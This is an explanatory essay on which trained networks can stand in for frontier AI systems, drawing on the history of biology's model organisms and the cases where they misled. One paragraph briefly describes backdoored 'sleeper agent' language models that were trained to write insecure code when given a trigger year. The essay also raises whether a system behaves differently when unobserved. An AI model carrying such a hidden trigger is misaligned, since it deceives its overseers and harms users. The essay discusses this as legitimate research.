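# What makes a reference network a good stand-in for frontier AI systems

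## What is a reference network, and why share one?

A reference network is a trained neural network that many groups study in the hope of learning about other networks. For a century, large communities of biologists have similarly studied model organisms, such as the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* and the house mouse, in depth as guides to other species. AI researchers most want to learn about frontier systems, the most capable AI systems of their time, whose weights developers usually keep private. Safety researchers would like to know how such a system arrives at an answer, and whether it would act differently if nobody were checking. Much of the detailed work on those questions uses smaller or older networks instead, because researchers have access to them. How much researchers can conclude about frontier systems from that work depends on the network they choose and the question they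 ask.

### What goes on inside a language model

Nearly every frontier system has a transformer at its core, a type of neural network that takes in a text and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The network first turns each token into a long list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen, and each layer adds to the numbers in every list. Each layer has attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. For example, if a novel has already mentioned Mrs Dalloway, attention heads can bring the surname forward when "Mrs" appears again. The rest of the layer consists of simple units called neurons, which work on each position separately. After the final layer, the network computes its probabilities from the last token's list.

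The weights are the numbers, billions of them in a large model, that determine how each of these steps transforms its input. An automatic training procedure sets them by repeatedly adjusting them to make the actual next token of the training text more probable. Developers usually add further training to turn the text predictor into an assistant, rewarding helpful answers and refusals of dangerous requests. After that, the weights don't change. Activations are the numbers the network computes while turning a particular input into an output, so they differ from text to text. Nobody writes down the rules by which the finished network works, and the weights have no labels.

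Interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers do. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) introduced terms that much of the field now uses. A feature is a direction in a layer's activations, meaning a weighted combination of neurons (sometimes just one) that responds to some property of the input. A circuit is a set of features together with the weights that connect them. In one circuit in the image classifier InceptionV1, a neuron in a middle layer detects cars by combining earlier features that respond to windows in the upper part of its field of view and wheels in the lower part. In the next layer, the network spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly respond to dogs. The paper calls this superposition and suggests that it lets a network represent more features than it has neurons. Superposition makes the network harder to interpret, because a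 single neuron may respond to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

Researchers look for features and circuits in several ways. In probing, they train a small classifier on the activations to see whether they carry some piece of information, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. Success shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it. Ablation tests whether the network uses a part, such as an attention head, by removing or zeroing it and measuring how the output changes. Sparse autoencoders, designed to address superposition, are auxiliary networks that rewrite a layer's activity as a small number of active features from a very large set, ideally with one meaning each. All of these methods require access to the activations, and ablation also requires the ability to change them, so someone who can only send text to a system and read the reply can't use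 any of them.

### Why not study the frontier directly?

Nearly everyone outside the companies that build frontier systems is in that position. In early December 2026 the leading systems are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. All are closed and less than six weeks old. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presented that model as Google's latest frontier model on 13 October, and *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) introduced a new strongest model fifteen days later. Anthropic moved from Fable 5.1 to 5.2 on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic, 2026), and OpenAI released the successor to GPT-6 Astra on 17 November (*OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, Rojas, 2026). Interpretability research is slower. Olah and colleagues spent thousands of hours studying individual neurons and still thought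 they had only scratched the surface of a single vision model.

Open-weight networks, whose developers publish the weights, are a few months behind proprietary ones in capability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days open-weight models took to match scores that proprietary models had already reached. On 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI capabilities, found an average lag of about four months in early 2026. Researchers can therefore look inside a network that is nearly as capable as the frontier.

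Researchers who want to know why a feature formed also need to know what the network trained on. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, and none came with the data recipe that the usual definition of open-source AI requires. Fully open networks, which come with their training data, code and checkpoints (copies saved at moments during training), are much rarer, though Mozilla mentions a Swiss public consortium that released the weights, data and training code of a national model. A new open-weight network also starts with no literature on its internals, and if every group moves to the newest release each season, no literature has time to form.

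The main argument for sharing a reference network is that researchers can build on what others have already learned about it. Biologists choose mice partly for this reason, though mice are also convenient to keep. If a mouse produces too much of a protein, somebody has probably already worked out what the protein does and which gene makes it. The drawback is that biologists know far less about nearly every other mammal.

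### The bet on InceptionV1

The idea of concentrating on one network developed in image recognition research. In March 2020 Olah and colleagues, then at OpenAI, opened the Circuits thread, a series of short articles with expert commentary in the online journal *Distill*. They mainly studied InceptionV1, which has around 10,000 neurons, few enough for a group of people to go through one by one. *Zoom In*, the opening essay, made three claims that Olah and colleagues described as speculative: features are the basic units of neural networks, weights connect features into circuits that people can understand, and analogous features and circuits form across different networks. They called the last claim universality.

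Their best-developed example was a family of curve detectors, neurons in an early layer that each respond to curves at one orientation. Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that these neurons really do detect curves:

- Images generated to excite the neurons as strongly as possible came out as curves.
- The photographs that excited them most contained curves at the expected angle.
- So did the artificial images that excited them, while straight lines and sharp corners had little effect.
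- When the researchers rotated an image, one neuron gradually fell silent and its neighbour in the family took over.
- The weights leading into the neurons amounted to a readable procedure for detecting curves.
- Later features that drew on the neurons were things like circles and spirals.
- When the researchers set the weights by hand, following their own explanation, the result behaved much like the original.

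This is strong evidence about InceptionV1, but the evidence for universality was much thinner. Olah and colleagues had seen curve detectors in other image classifiers, including AlexNet, VGG19 and a residual network, and a couple of low-level features in networks trained on photographs of places instead of the usual ImageNet collection. They called this evidence anecdotal. They warned that if universality turned out mostly false, researchers would have to restrict themselves to a handful of socially important networks and "hope they stop changing every year", but such networks now change every few weeks.

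OpenAI's *Microscope*, a website from the same year, extended the approach to eight image classifiers, which the company described as "model organisms" (the same announcement later says nine). It offered ready-made visualizations of every significant layer and neuron, each with its own link. A researcher could write that neuron 447 in a certain layer of InceptionV1 detects cars and draws on neuron 373 for wheels and neuron 237 for windows in the layer before, and a reader at another institution could look at all three in seconds. The links also made clear which network people were talking about, which mattered because five versions of InceptionV1 were in circulation. And they saved others the hundreds of hours of processor time needed to produce the visualizations.

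### Looking for the fruit fly of transformers

By late 2022 most of the interest had moved to language models, and nothing had taken InceptionV1's place. Conjecture's *Current themes in mechanistic interpretability research* (2022), a digest of conversations among researchers at Conjecture, Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepMind and elsewhere, asked which network should be the field's *Drosophila* and which its mouse. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey et al., 2025), a long review of the field, returned to the question with criteria that go back to Conjecture's list. It placed the question under validation, which suggests a reason to share a reference network, since it is easier to find out whether an explanation is wrong when many people know the network well.

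The field probably needs several reference networks of different sizes, all easy to use and openly available, so that independent researchers can study the same networks as company teams. Each training recipe should be run with multiple seeds, which set the random starting point of training, so that researchers can check whether a result comes from the recipe or from one lucky run. The training process should also be replicable, with many checkpoints and a record of the data behind each step. Finally, the choice of network should balance how easy it is to interpret against how typical it is.

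Large networks can learn more interesting representations, but many researchers lack the resources to work with them. A network may also be easy to interpret because it is unusual. Conjecture's example was SoLU networks, a transformer variant whose neurons seem easier to understand. Developers mostly do not use that design in their products, so a researcher who studies it may get clear results but have no good grounds for generalizing them.

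Most of these criteria concern working with a network. Only typicality concerns how a network relates to other networks, and the Conjecture list leaves open what it should be typical of and how to check.

### Three things with one name

OpenAI used "model organisms" for ordinary image classifiers. AI papers now also use the phrase for two other kinds of network, and the three kinds have different counterparts in biology.

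An ordinary network that people study in depth is like a wild-type species, which scientists found rather than engineered. Google's Gemma series is probably the clearest case among language models. Google trained these open-weight networks in the normal way and also published Gemma Scope, a large collection of sparse autoencoders for studying them. Researchers hope that what they learn from Gemma will hold in other model families. The term "reference network" refers to networks used in this way, which is the use closest to the biologist's own.

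Geneticists also make knockouts, animals in which they have disabled one gene. If brown mice turn white without the gene, it presumably helps produce brown pigment, though finding out how may take much more work. The AI counterpart is a network with one step of its training changed or left out. For example, a "helpful-only" model is trained to be helpful but not to avoid harm, and Talkie, a language model, was trained only on text written before 1930. Comparing such a network with similar ones trained normally can show what the changed or missing step contributes.

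A researcher using a disease model starts from a trait. In the 1910s and 1920s, breeders of inbred mice noticed that the females of one strain were extremely prone to mammary tumours, and other strains now develop kidney disease or something like Alzheimer's. It is often unclear whether such a mouse has the human disease or only similar symptoms. AI researchers similarly train networks to show a known behaviour so that they can study it or test methods for finding it. One example is the "sleeper agents" that Anthropic researchers built in 2024, which wrote insecure code when the prompt gave a particular year. "Planted-trait network" is a clearer name for these than "model organism", which can then refer only to living species. Researchers disagree about how closely a planted trait resembles one that arises unplanned.

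The line between ordinary networks and those with planted traits is not sharp. Some companies train their models to avoid political subjects, so an apparently ordinary open-weight network can have planted traits. AI researchers do have one advantage over biologists, who cannot rerun the evolution of the mouse. With enough money, AI researchers can rerun something like a network's original training with one thing changed.

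### Target, scope and transfer

Philosophers of biology distinguish a model's target, the phenomenon researchers use it to study, from its scope, the range of other systems to which they intend the results to apply. In the knockout experiment on coat colour, the target is pigmentation, and the scope might be all furred mammals or only mice. In the work on curve detectors, the target was how a network recognizes curves, and the intended scope was image classifiers in general.

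The same network can support a wide scope for one target and a narrow scope for another. InceptionV1 also contains an elaborate circuit for dog heads, with separate pathways for heads that face left and heads that face right. The pathways inhibit each other and then merge into neurons that respond to both. The circuit probably exists because a network has to tell apart about a hundred breeds of dog to do well on ImageNet. A network trained on photographs of places would be much less likely to form one. A researcher generalizing from InceptionV1 to other classifiers would therefore have a stronger case for curves than for dog heads, even if the work on both were equally careful. Asking whether a network is representative makes little sense without first naming the target and the scope.

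A transfer claim states that a finding or method established in one network also holds or works in another. "Other classifiers have curve detectors too" is a claim about a finding, while "The seven tests will also identify features correctly in other classifiers" is about a method. A method can transfer when a finding doesn't, and vice versa. Olah and colleagues found that their tests, with some adjustment, also worked for neurons unrelated to curves, so the tests might be useful in a network that shares no features with InceptionV1. Conversely, a frontier system could contain the same features as a small network, but the method that first found them, inspecting neurons one at a time by eye, would not work at that size.

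The two kinds of claim need different evidence. To show that a finding holds in the other network, researchers have to check that network or give a good reason to expect the same thing there. To show that a method works, they have to show that it gives correct answers, which is difficult in a network that nobody understands yet. This is one reason to build planted-trait networks, where the researchers know at least part of the answer because they put it there.

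## How did a few species become biology's shared references?

The fruit fly, the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* and the small weed *Arabidopsis thaliana* became references largely because they were convenient and many researchers invested in them. Most of the people who first bred flies in laboratories weren't trying to learn about humans. None of them could compare fly and human genes, as biologists now can when they claim that a finding in flies also holds in humans. For the fly and the worm, the best evidence that results applied widely came decades after researchers chose them.

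### Morgan's flies

Kohler (1999) argues in *Moral Economy, Material Culture, and Community in Drosophila Genetics* that Thomas Hunt Morgan of Columbia University discovered the value of *Drosophila* for genetics by accident. Flies had been in laboratories for about a decade, mostly for student projects, because they were easy to find in autumn and cheap to replace when a beginner killed them. Morgan was using them to study evolution, and wanted to test Hugo de Vries's idea that a species under intense selection enters a "mutating period", in which it varies far more than usual. Biology students usually hear instead that he chose the fly for genetics because it can produce a new generation in ten days, has up to a thousand offspring and tolerates life in a bottle.

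Morgan saw nothing of the kind for about two years. Between January and May 1910, mutants began to appear, including a fly with white eyes instead of red. The trait was inherited in the ratios Mendel had found in peas, but only males showed it, and Morgan had to accept that genes sit on particular chromosomes. He gave up nearly all his other projects when a dozen or so more mutants turned up, and in early 1911 he wrote to a colleague, "Who could have foreseen such a deluge."

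Kohler thinks the mutants appeared then because Morgan's experiments had become very large. Visible mutations occur in perhaps a few flies per hundred thousand, so a small experiment will usually contain none. William Castle at Harvard was probably breeding enough flies to find some, but he only wanted to know how well inbred flies reproduced. To save time, he counted pupae and did not inspect large numbers of adults. Castle was a competent biologist, but his way of using the fly kept him from seeing its great advantage for genetics.

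### Building a standard fly

On 5 May 1912 two of Morgan's students, Alfred Sturtevant and Calvin Bridges, began a project to map the fly's genes. Chromosomes come in pairs, and the two members of a pair can swap segments when an egg forms. A swap is more likely to separate two genes that lie far apart than two that lie close together, so the frequency of separation indicates the distance between them. If a mother carries two mutations on the same chromosome and 5 in 100 of her offspring inherit only one of them, the genes are about 5 units apart. Counting more flies makes the estimate more precise, but breeding them also produces new mutants to map, and Kohler compares the project to a breeder reactor, which makes more fuel than it uses.

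Wild flies varied too much for mapping. Their chromosomes carried many hidden genes that altered or masked the effects of others, and results differed with the flies' origin, food and temperature. Inconsistent results were dangerous for a new and controversial method, because other biologists could reasonably suspect that it worked only at Columbia. The group first tried correction factors, which didn't help much, and then standardized the food, the bottles and the crosses. Finally, over about a decade, Bridges rebuilt the fly by assembling chromosomes from many different stocks, choosing material that gave the results Mendelian theory predicted.

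That made the standard fly excellent for mapping, but also unusual. A geneticist could not have used it to learn how closely wild flies follow Mendel's rules, because Bridges had selected it partly for following them.

The group sent its stocks, including mutants it had not yet published on, free to any qualified researcher who asked. In return, recipients were supposed to disclose their plans and share their own stocks on request. A researcher could claim a problem for a while, but the flies were shared property. When the geneticist Curt Stern asked the group to leave him a problem that both had started on, Sturtevant replied that nobody had copyright on a problem.

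Kohler credits this exchange with turning a local technique into the standard form of genetics, because it let people elsewhere make the method work themselves. It also helped Morgan's group, which could not keep up with its own mutants. Morgan did not claim much virtue for sharing them: "Drosophila is like the air we breathe—there is enough for all." Researchers whose species had few useful mutants might have been less generous.

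### From a tool of genetics to a model of other animals

Morgan and his students expected chromosomes to work in much the same way in other species, but geneticists could check that directly by crossing those species. Few people expected a fly to reveal how a vertebrate embryo forms. Many biologists thought the fly group was wrong to give up embryology and evolution for the mechanics of chromosomes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026), researchers at first compared *D. melanogaster* mainly with closely related flies. It became a model for other species only with the rise of molecular biology from the 1950s.

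The most striking evidence of the fruit fly's reach came from embryology and began with an early mutant. In 1915 Bridges found a fly in which the small balancing organs behind the wings had partly turned into a second pair of wings. Geneticists kept the stock alive, and Edward Lewis at Caltech spent decades studying this mutation and others like it. In a different mutant, legs grow where the antennae should be. Genes of this kind seem to control which body part cells form.

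In 1983 researchers in Basel and Indiana found that several of these genes share a nearly identical stretch of about 180 DNA letters, now known as the homeobox. The Basel group and others then used the fly sequence as a probe, a piece of DNA that sticks to similar sequences, and found matches in frogs, mice and humans. The homeobox encodes the part of a protein that binds to DNA, which lets the protein switch other genes on or off. By the end of the decade biologists also knew that the mouse's versions of these genes lie along its chromosomes in the same order as the fly's. In both animals this order roughly matches the head-to-tail order of the body regions where the genes act.

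This is much stronger evidence than a general appeal to common ancestry, but it supports only the claim that flies and vertebrates use related genes to mark out regions of the body. They build different things in those regions, so someone who wants to know how a mouse makes a rib still has to study mice.

Ankeny and Leonelli (2020), in *Model Organisms*, treat the homeobox as an exception. In the early years of most model organisms, biologists knew of few specific relationships between their species and the ones they hoped to explain. They assumed that evolution had conserved the basic processes, and they left the proof for later.

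### Brenner's worm

Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist in Cambridge, chose his animal much more deliberately. In 1963 he thought the classic problems of molecular biology were solved or soon would be, and he wanted to study development and the nervous system with the genetic methods that had worked well on bacteria. He needed an animal with a short life cycle that he could grow easily and handle in large numbers, almost like a microbe. He also wanted it to have few cells, so researchers could study them all. He first proposed the worm *C. briggsae* but settled on a relative, *C. elegans*, which is about a millimetre long, transparent and ready to reproduce after three or four days. Most of the worms are hermaphrodites that fertilize themselves, so one mutant is enough to found a stock.

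Unlike Morgan, Brenner was motivated partly by the hope of finding general principles that would apply to other species. But his requirements for the animal were all about how practical it was to work with, and he had no evidence that a worm's development would resemble a mammal's.

The worm's small number of cells proved useful first. John Sulston and his colleagues watched living worms under a microscope and recorded each cell division, and by 1983 they had traced every cell in the adult body back to the fertilized egg. (Other members of the Cambridge group mapped the connections between the worm's neurons.) The lineage is almost the same in every individual. A hermaphrodite produces 1,090 body cells, not counting the cells that become eggs and sperm, and the same 131 die at predictable moments during development, leaving 959.

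Biologists already knew that cells die as a normal part of development, but they lacked a good way to find the genes responsible. The lineage gave them one by showing exactly which cells should die, so researchers could look for mutants in which those cells were still there. In 1986 Robert Horvitz's group at MIT reported that nearly all of the 131 cells survive in worms that lack either of two genes, *ced-3* and *ced-4*. A third gene, *ced-9*, protects cells that should live.

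Evidence from humans followed in the early 1990s, about thirty years after Brenner's proposal. Researchers at Stanford inserted *BCL-2*, a human gene that keeps cells alive and is overactive in many lymphomas, into worms, where it prevented some of the cell deaths. Horvitz's group then found that *ced-9* resembles *BCL-2* and that *ced-3* resembles the gene for a human enzyme. The Stanford experiment is particularly persuasive because it tested whether the human gene could work in worms, which similar DNA sequences alone would not have shown.

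Worm researchers had funding that suited slow work. The Medical Research Council supported the Cambridge laboratory from the 1960s and, as Ankeny and Leonelli note, did not require prompt journal articles. Researchers shared techniques and early results in a newsletter, and from 1978 they could order strains from a formal stock centre.

### Arabidopsis and its infrastructure

*Arabidopsis* is a small relative of cabbage with no commercial value. Friedrich Laibach collected and promoted it in Germany from the 1930s, and George Rédei later worked on it in the United States, but it attracted a large community only when plant biologists took up molecular methods. By then it was known to have a very small genome, which made its genes easier to isolate. Inserting new genes into it later proved easy too. Ankeny and Leonelli (2011), in *What's so special about model organisms?*, report that *Arabidopsis*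 researchers describe the original choice as "fortunate", since several of the plant's advantages became clear only later.

Its advocates did care whether results would carry over to other species. They told funders that basic work on a weed would help people understand crops, though, as with the animals, this was largely untested. They were also unusually good at organizing. A multinational committee coordinated projects, and leading researchers, one of whom summed up the ethos as "share and survive", pressed others to share results before publication.

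Two linked stock centres, in Britain and the United States, took over the seed collections, with Laibach's still at their core. In 2000 The Arabidopsis Information Resource, or TAIR, replaced several less systematic databases. The stock centres and the database coordinated their records, so a biologist could look up a gene, read what others had found about it and order seeds of a plant with that gene altered. Newcomers no longer needed personal contacts in the field or had to read decades of papers first.

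### The repertoire

Ankeny and Leonelli argue that convenient biology cannot explain these successes by itself. They use the word "repertoire" for the whole set of conditions that lets research on a species continue for decades, and they group the conditions under three headings:

- **The organism:** how quickly it breeds, how easy it is to keep and to modify genetically, whether standard strains exist, and how many species and phenomena researchers take it to represent.
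- **The community:** a shared assumption that evolution conserves basic processes, the habit of exchanging materials and data, stock centres and databases, energetic leaders, and long-term funding.
- **The wider landscape:** governments that expect basic biology to benefit medicine and farming, rules on intellectual property that allow exchange, and institutions willing to hire people and build facilities.

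These conditions depend on each other. Laboratories could give away so many stocks, for example, only because public money covered much of the cost. The largest boost came from the Human Genome Project in the 1990s, which also paid to sequence the genomes of a few other species. Ankeny and Leonelli doubt that newer candidates will get funding on that scale.

The account is weak in that it describes species that succeeded. A successful species attracts money and databases, so it is hard to tell which items caused the success and which followed from it. The mouse also fits the account poorly. It is the most widely used animal in research on human disease, but mouse researchers have no unified community or central stock centre, and companies have sold mouse strains and restricted data for decades. Ankeny and Leonelli accept that the mouse lacks much of the repertoire. So a species can dominate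 a field without much of it, at least when medical and commercial demand is strong.

### Species that fell behind

The flour moth *Ephestia kühniella* once looked like a serious rival to the fruit fly. In the 1930s Alfred Kühn's group in Göttingen transplanted tissue from normal moths into mutants with red eyes. The mutants' eyes darkened, which meant they lacked a substance that the normal tissue supplied. This was early evidence that genes act by controlling chemical reactions. But George Beadle and Boris Ephrussi were doing similar transplants in *Drosophila*, where they could draw on a large collection of mapped eye-colour mutants. Despite the good results from *Ephestia*, other laboratories did not switch to it, and it did not remain in wide use as long as the fly.

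Experimenters used the guinea pig for much longer, starting in the seventeenth century, and research on it contributed to the germ theory of disease, the discovery of vitamin C and vaccines for diphtheria and cholera. Guinea pigs get a disease like scurvy on a poor diet and pigeons don't, so guinea pigs were clearly the better model for studying scurvy. But they breed slowly and have few young. Ankeny and Leonelli explain that mice and rats displaced them by the middle of the twentieth century as genetics became more important. Guinea pigs were still as much like humans as before, but researchers were now asking questions that required many generations of animals.

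The African clawed frog, *Xenopus laevis*, had the same problem but remained a shared reference. Its embryos are large and develop outside the mother, so embryologists can easily operate on them. Its genetics are much harder to study because it has four sets of chromosomes where most animals have two. When a researcher disables a gene, another copy may do the same job. While fly and worm researchers were finding dozens of developmental genes, frog researchers mostly could not. The frog became more useful for genetics once researchers had genome sequences, gene editing and a related species with two sets of chromosomes.

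### An official list

In 2000 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, published a list of model organisms that included the mouse, rat, fruit fly, zebrafish, *Xenopus*, *C. elegans*, a social amoeba and budding yeast. NIH added *Arabidopsis* the next year, and by 2007 the list had thirteen entries, including the chicken and the water flea. *Xenopus* was on the original list despite its difficulties, so NIH evidently did not require a complete repertoire.

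The list gave these species official status, and other biologists soon began to present their own organisms as models too. In 2016, NIH deputy director Michael Lauer described an internal study which found that proposals using model organisms won grants at a higher rate than NIH applications overall. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that publications on particular species rose along with funding for those species. Neither finding shows how much the list mattered, because NIH had chosen species that were already productive, and reviewers might have favoured them anyway.

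It is also unclear whether the listed species displaced others in research. In the journal *Genetics*, the proportion of articles on other species has fallen sharply since 1960. But Peirson and colleagues (2017) analysed more than 800,000 publications and found that the share using model organisms fell from about 26–28% in the 1980s to 21–22% in the 2010s. Research may have become concentrated on a few species in genetics, but only weakly or not at all in biology as a whole.

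### Who pays for the upkeep?

A shared species needs continuous work, most of which produces no discoveries. Biologists still can't reliably freeze flies and revive them, so someone has to move every stock onto fresh food about every two weeks. The stock centre in Bloomington, Indiana, employs around 55 people to do this for more than 70,000 stocks. In 1997 a smaller centre in Ohio lost its federal funding and closed. It had kept its flies in excellent condition, but critics complained that the collection was out of date and that its records did not follow the naming rules of FlyBase, the database fly researchers share. Many of its stocks went to Bloomington.

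Databases face the same difficulty. The US National Science Foundation phased out its funding for TAIR, ending it in 2013. TAIR's staff set up a non-profit, Phoenix Bioinformatics, which began charging universities and companies for full access. New data became free to everyone after a year. Subscriptions kept the curators employed, but they also meant paying for the newest data in a resource that the community had built by sharing.

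FlyBase lost its main grant more suddenly. In May 2025 the Trump administration cancelled NIH's grants to Harvard, including FlyBase's, which also paid for teams in Indiana and in Cambridge, England. According to The Transmitter's *FlyBase funding squashed amid Harvard grant terminations*, the database had received federal support for more than thirty years. FlyBase (2025) told users in a letter that the grant was worth over $2 million a year and that Harvard was laying off all eight of its FlyBase staff. A federal judge struck down the Harvard cuts in September, but The Harvard Crimson reported the following week that no money had reached FlyBase. Donations from researchers, charities and the Wellcome Trust kept it online.

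The recovery has been partial. In March 2026 FlyBase (2026) announced that NIH had restored funding for the American teams, but not for Cambridge, because the agency had stopped passing money to foreign partners through American grants. The Cambridge curators do most of the work of reading new papers and entering what they report about genes and mutants. In July FlyBase was asking every laboratory to contribute $250 a year for each person who works on flies. It plans to merge with the databases for other model organisms by 2028.

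Other databases are in trouble too. *Sustainability during instability* (Imker, 2025) examines nine long-running databases that had received American federal money, including one on the anatomy of *C. elegans*. Some had already lost funding, and the people who ran them expected closures to deprive their fields of expertise and easy access to data. For FlyBase, the more immediate danger is that the site stays online with nobody to update it. Fly researchers could still look up earlier findings, but new discoveries would again be scattered across thousands of papers.

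## Where did biology's model species mislead?

Stock centres and databases make a species easier to study without making it more like other species. Biologists have repeatedly expected findings to apply to more species than they did. Sometimes the species studied differed from others in a way nobody had thought to check. In other cases, including some very expensive ones, people blamed the animal when the experiments had been too small or too careless to support a conclusion.

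### What is true of *E. coli*

Molecular biologists worked out the basics of how genes function mostly by studying the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* and the viruses that infect it. Jacques Monod, one of the leaders of this work, liked to say that whatever is true of *E. coli* is also true of the elephant. He was right about a great deal. Bacteria and elephants both copy genes from DNA into messenger RNA and translate the message into protein, using almost the same genetic code.

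In 1964 Charles Yanofsky's group at Stanford showed that the mutations in one *E. coli* gene lie in the same order as the amino acids they alter in the protein. Biologists naturally pictured a gene as one unbroken stretch of DNA, and few saw a reason to expect animal genes to be different.

In 1977 two groups, Phillip Sharp's at MIT and Richard Roberts's at Cold Spring Harbor, were studying adenovirus, which infects human cells and relies on their machinery. They let viral messenger RNA pair with the DNA it came from and looked at the result under an electron microscope. Loops of unpaired DNA stuck out between the paired stretches, whereas a continuous gene would have paired along its whole length. The cell had copied the entire region into RNA and then cut pieces out of the copy. Other groups soon found similar interruptions in the genes of rabbits, mice and chickens. Most human genes have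 several, and a cell can make more than one protein from the same gene by joining the remaining pieces in different ways.

Yanofsky's result still holds in animals, since the pieces of a gene stay in the same order. Biologists were wrong to assume that nothing lay between them. In Monod's defence, they could study split genes in detail only with enzymes and techniques from bacteria. But his slogan covered many separate claims, and confirming that elephants use the same genetic code gave no evidence about how their genes are laid out.

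### Two verdicts on the same mice

Severe burns, injuries and infections can cause inflammation throughout the body, which is often fatal. By 2013 researchers had run nearly 150 clinical trials of drugs meant to block this response in critically ill patients, and every one had failed. Researchers had relied heavily on mice to choose the drugs, so *Genomic responses in mouse models poorly mimic human inflammatory diseases* (Seok, Warren and colleagues, 2013) compared gene activity in the white blood cells of the two species. The human samples came from 167 people with serious injuries, 244 with burns and four healthy volunteers given a low dose of endotoxin, a bacterial poison. Each condition had a matching mouse model, with 16 treated animals and 16 controls.

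They selected the genes whose activity had at least doubled or halved in humans and found mouse counterparts for 4,918 of them. In burned patients and injured patients, 97% of these genes changed in the same direction. R², which measures how much of the variation in one set of changes the other accounts for, was 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 1. Between humans and mice, R² was never above 0.09, and only 47–63% of the genes changed in the same direction, where chance would give 50%. The mice's gene activity also recovered within four days, while the patients' often stayed disturbed for months.

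Takao and Miyakawa (2015), in *Genomic responses in mouse models greatly mimic human inflammatory diseases*, reanalysed the same data and found that 77–93% of genes changed in the same direction in mice and humans. The results differed because the two groups counted different genes, not because either made an arithmetic mistake. Seok and colleagues counted every gene that responded in humans, whether or not it responded in mice, while Takao and Miyakawa counted only genes that changed significantly in both.

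The two methods can give very different results for the same data. Suppose 100 genes respond in patients, and 20 of them also respond in mice, 17 in the same direction. The other 80 barely change in mice, so about 40 of them will match the patients' direction by chance. By the first method, about 57 of the 100 genes agree, hardly better than chance. By the second, 17 of 20 agree, or 85%. Both figures fall within the ranges the two groups reported.

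The second method is reasonable for someone who wants to know whether the shared part of the response works similarly. It is less useful to a drug developer who has only mouse data, because the filter requires knowing which genes change in humans. When Seok and colleagues started instead from the genes that respond in mice, the correlations involving mice rose only slightly, to an R² of at most 0.22.

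The choice of statistic widened the gap between the two analyses. The Hospitalist, a medical news outlet, gives both groups' results for human burns as R, the unsquared correlation. R was 0.14–0.28 in the first analysis and 0.36–0.59 in the second. Squaring 0.59 gives 0.35, so the mice account for at most about a third of the variation, even in the favourable analysis.

The comparison was also somewhat unfair to mice as a model. Patients had received drugs and surgery, and their burns covered a median of 53% of the body, against 25% in the mice. Nobody had a way to keep mice with much larger burns alive. Mice also tolerate endotoxin far better than people, so a stronger dose might have produced a response closer to the human one.

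In *Defining the optimal animal model for translational research*, Weidner, Steinfath and colleagues (2016) used all the measured genes, rather than only those that passed a cutoff, to test which inflammatory pathways (groups of genes that work together) became more or less active. They found significant agreement in 57% of comparisons between human and mouse studies, compared with 96% between human studies. Mice injected with the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* resembled most of the human studies well, while mice that received endotoxin through a stomach tube did not resemble them at all. When Weidner and colleagues applied Takao and Miyakawa's method to the wider data, 121 of 137 comparisons came out significant, so that method could not separate the good mouse models from the poor ones. Their own method still depends on which pathways count as inflammatory. But the large difference between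 two ways of making a mouse ill suggests that asking whether mice in general are like humans is the wrong question.

Some readers, meanwhile, had overgeneralized in the opposite direction from Monod. The 2013 commentary *Inflammatory findings on species extrapolations* found "no reason to believe" that mice would match humans better in any other field, but one result about white blood cells can't support such a broad claim. Dirnagl noted in the blog post *Pick one* (2014) that hundreds of newspapers and blogs had covered the first paper, and predicted that the second would get much less attention.

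### Bad mice or bad experiments?

Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) destroys the nerve cells that control muscles. The standard mouse for testing ALS drugs carries 23 copies of a mutant human gene, *SOD1*, which causes a small proportion of cases. By 2008 at least 50 publications had described treatments that made these mice live longer. Only one of the drugs, riluzole, had worked in patients, and it adds perhaps two months of life.

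Scott, Kranz and colleagues (2008), in *Design, power, and interpretation of studies in the standard murine model*, tested how often chance alone could make a drug appear to work. Their institute had tested more than 70 drugs on 18,000 mice without finding one that significantly extended survival. Using the survival records of untreated mice, they simulated drug trials by randomly assigning a few mice to a "treated" group and a few others to a control group, then comparing the groups' average lifespans. With four mice per group and no other precautions, the averages differed by more than 5% in 58% of the trials, although none of the mice had received a drug.

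Some mice had died of infections or injuries unrelated to ALS. Others had lost copies of the gene and lived much longer. Leaving out both kinds reduced the false effects to 36% of trials. Siblings tend to die at similar ages, so matching littermates across the two groups reduced them further, to 30%. With 24 mice per group and all these precautions, the false effects practically disappeared. Most published studies had used five to ten mice per group, and few mentioned any of these precautions. Of 81 published effects, 69 were within the range that Scott and colleagues could produce without a drug.

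They then retested eight of the drugs properly, and none had a significant effect. One that had originally extended life by 49% now extended it by about 2%. The effect of the anti-inflammatory drug celecoxib fell from around 20% to 0.5%. Riluzole had no measurable effect either, though the retest could not have detected an effect as small as the one it has in humans.

Celecoxib, creatine and minocycline failed in patients, and in careful experiments they failed in mice too, which is some evidence that the mouse is a good model. But Scott and colleagues also raised the possibility that 23 copies of the gene make the disease so aggressive that only a drug acting on SOD1 itself could help. In that case most drugs would fail in the mouse whether or not they worked in patients, so matching failures aren't enough to validate the model. It also has to show a benefit from a drug that works in patients.

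Tofersen, which reduces production of the SOD1 protein, may be a case where results in rodents correctly predicted a drug's effect in people. It extended survival in rodents and reduced their muscle loss, and Ludolph and Wiesenfarth (2025), in *Tofersen and other antisense oligonucleotides in ALS*, argue that this predicted its effect in people with *SOD1* mutations. They think the prediction held because the mutant protein was known to cause ALS in both species and researchers could measure in both whether the drug was lowering it.

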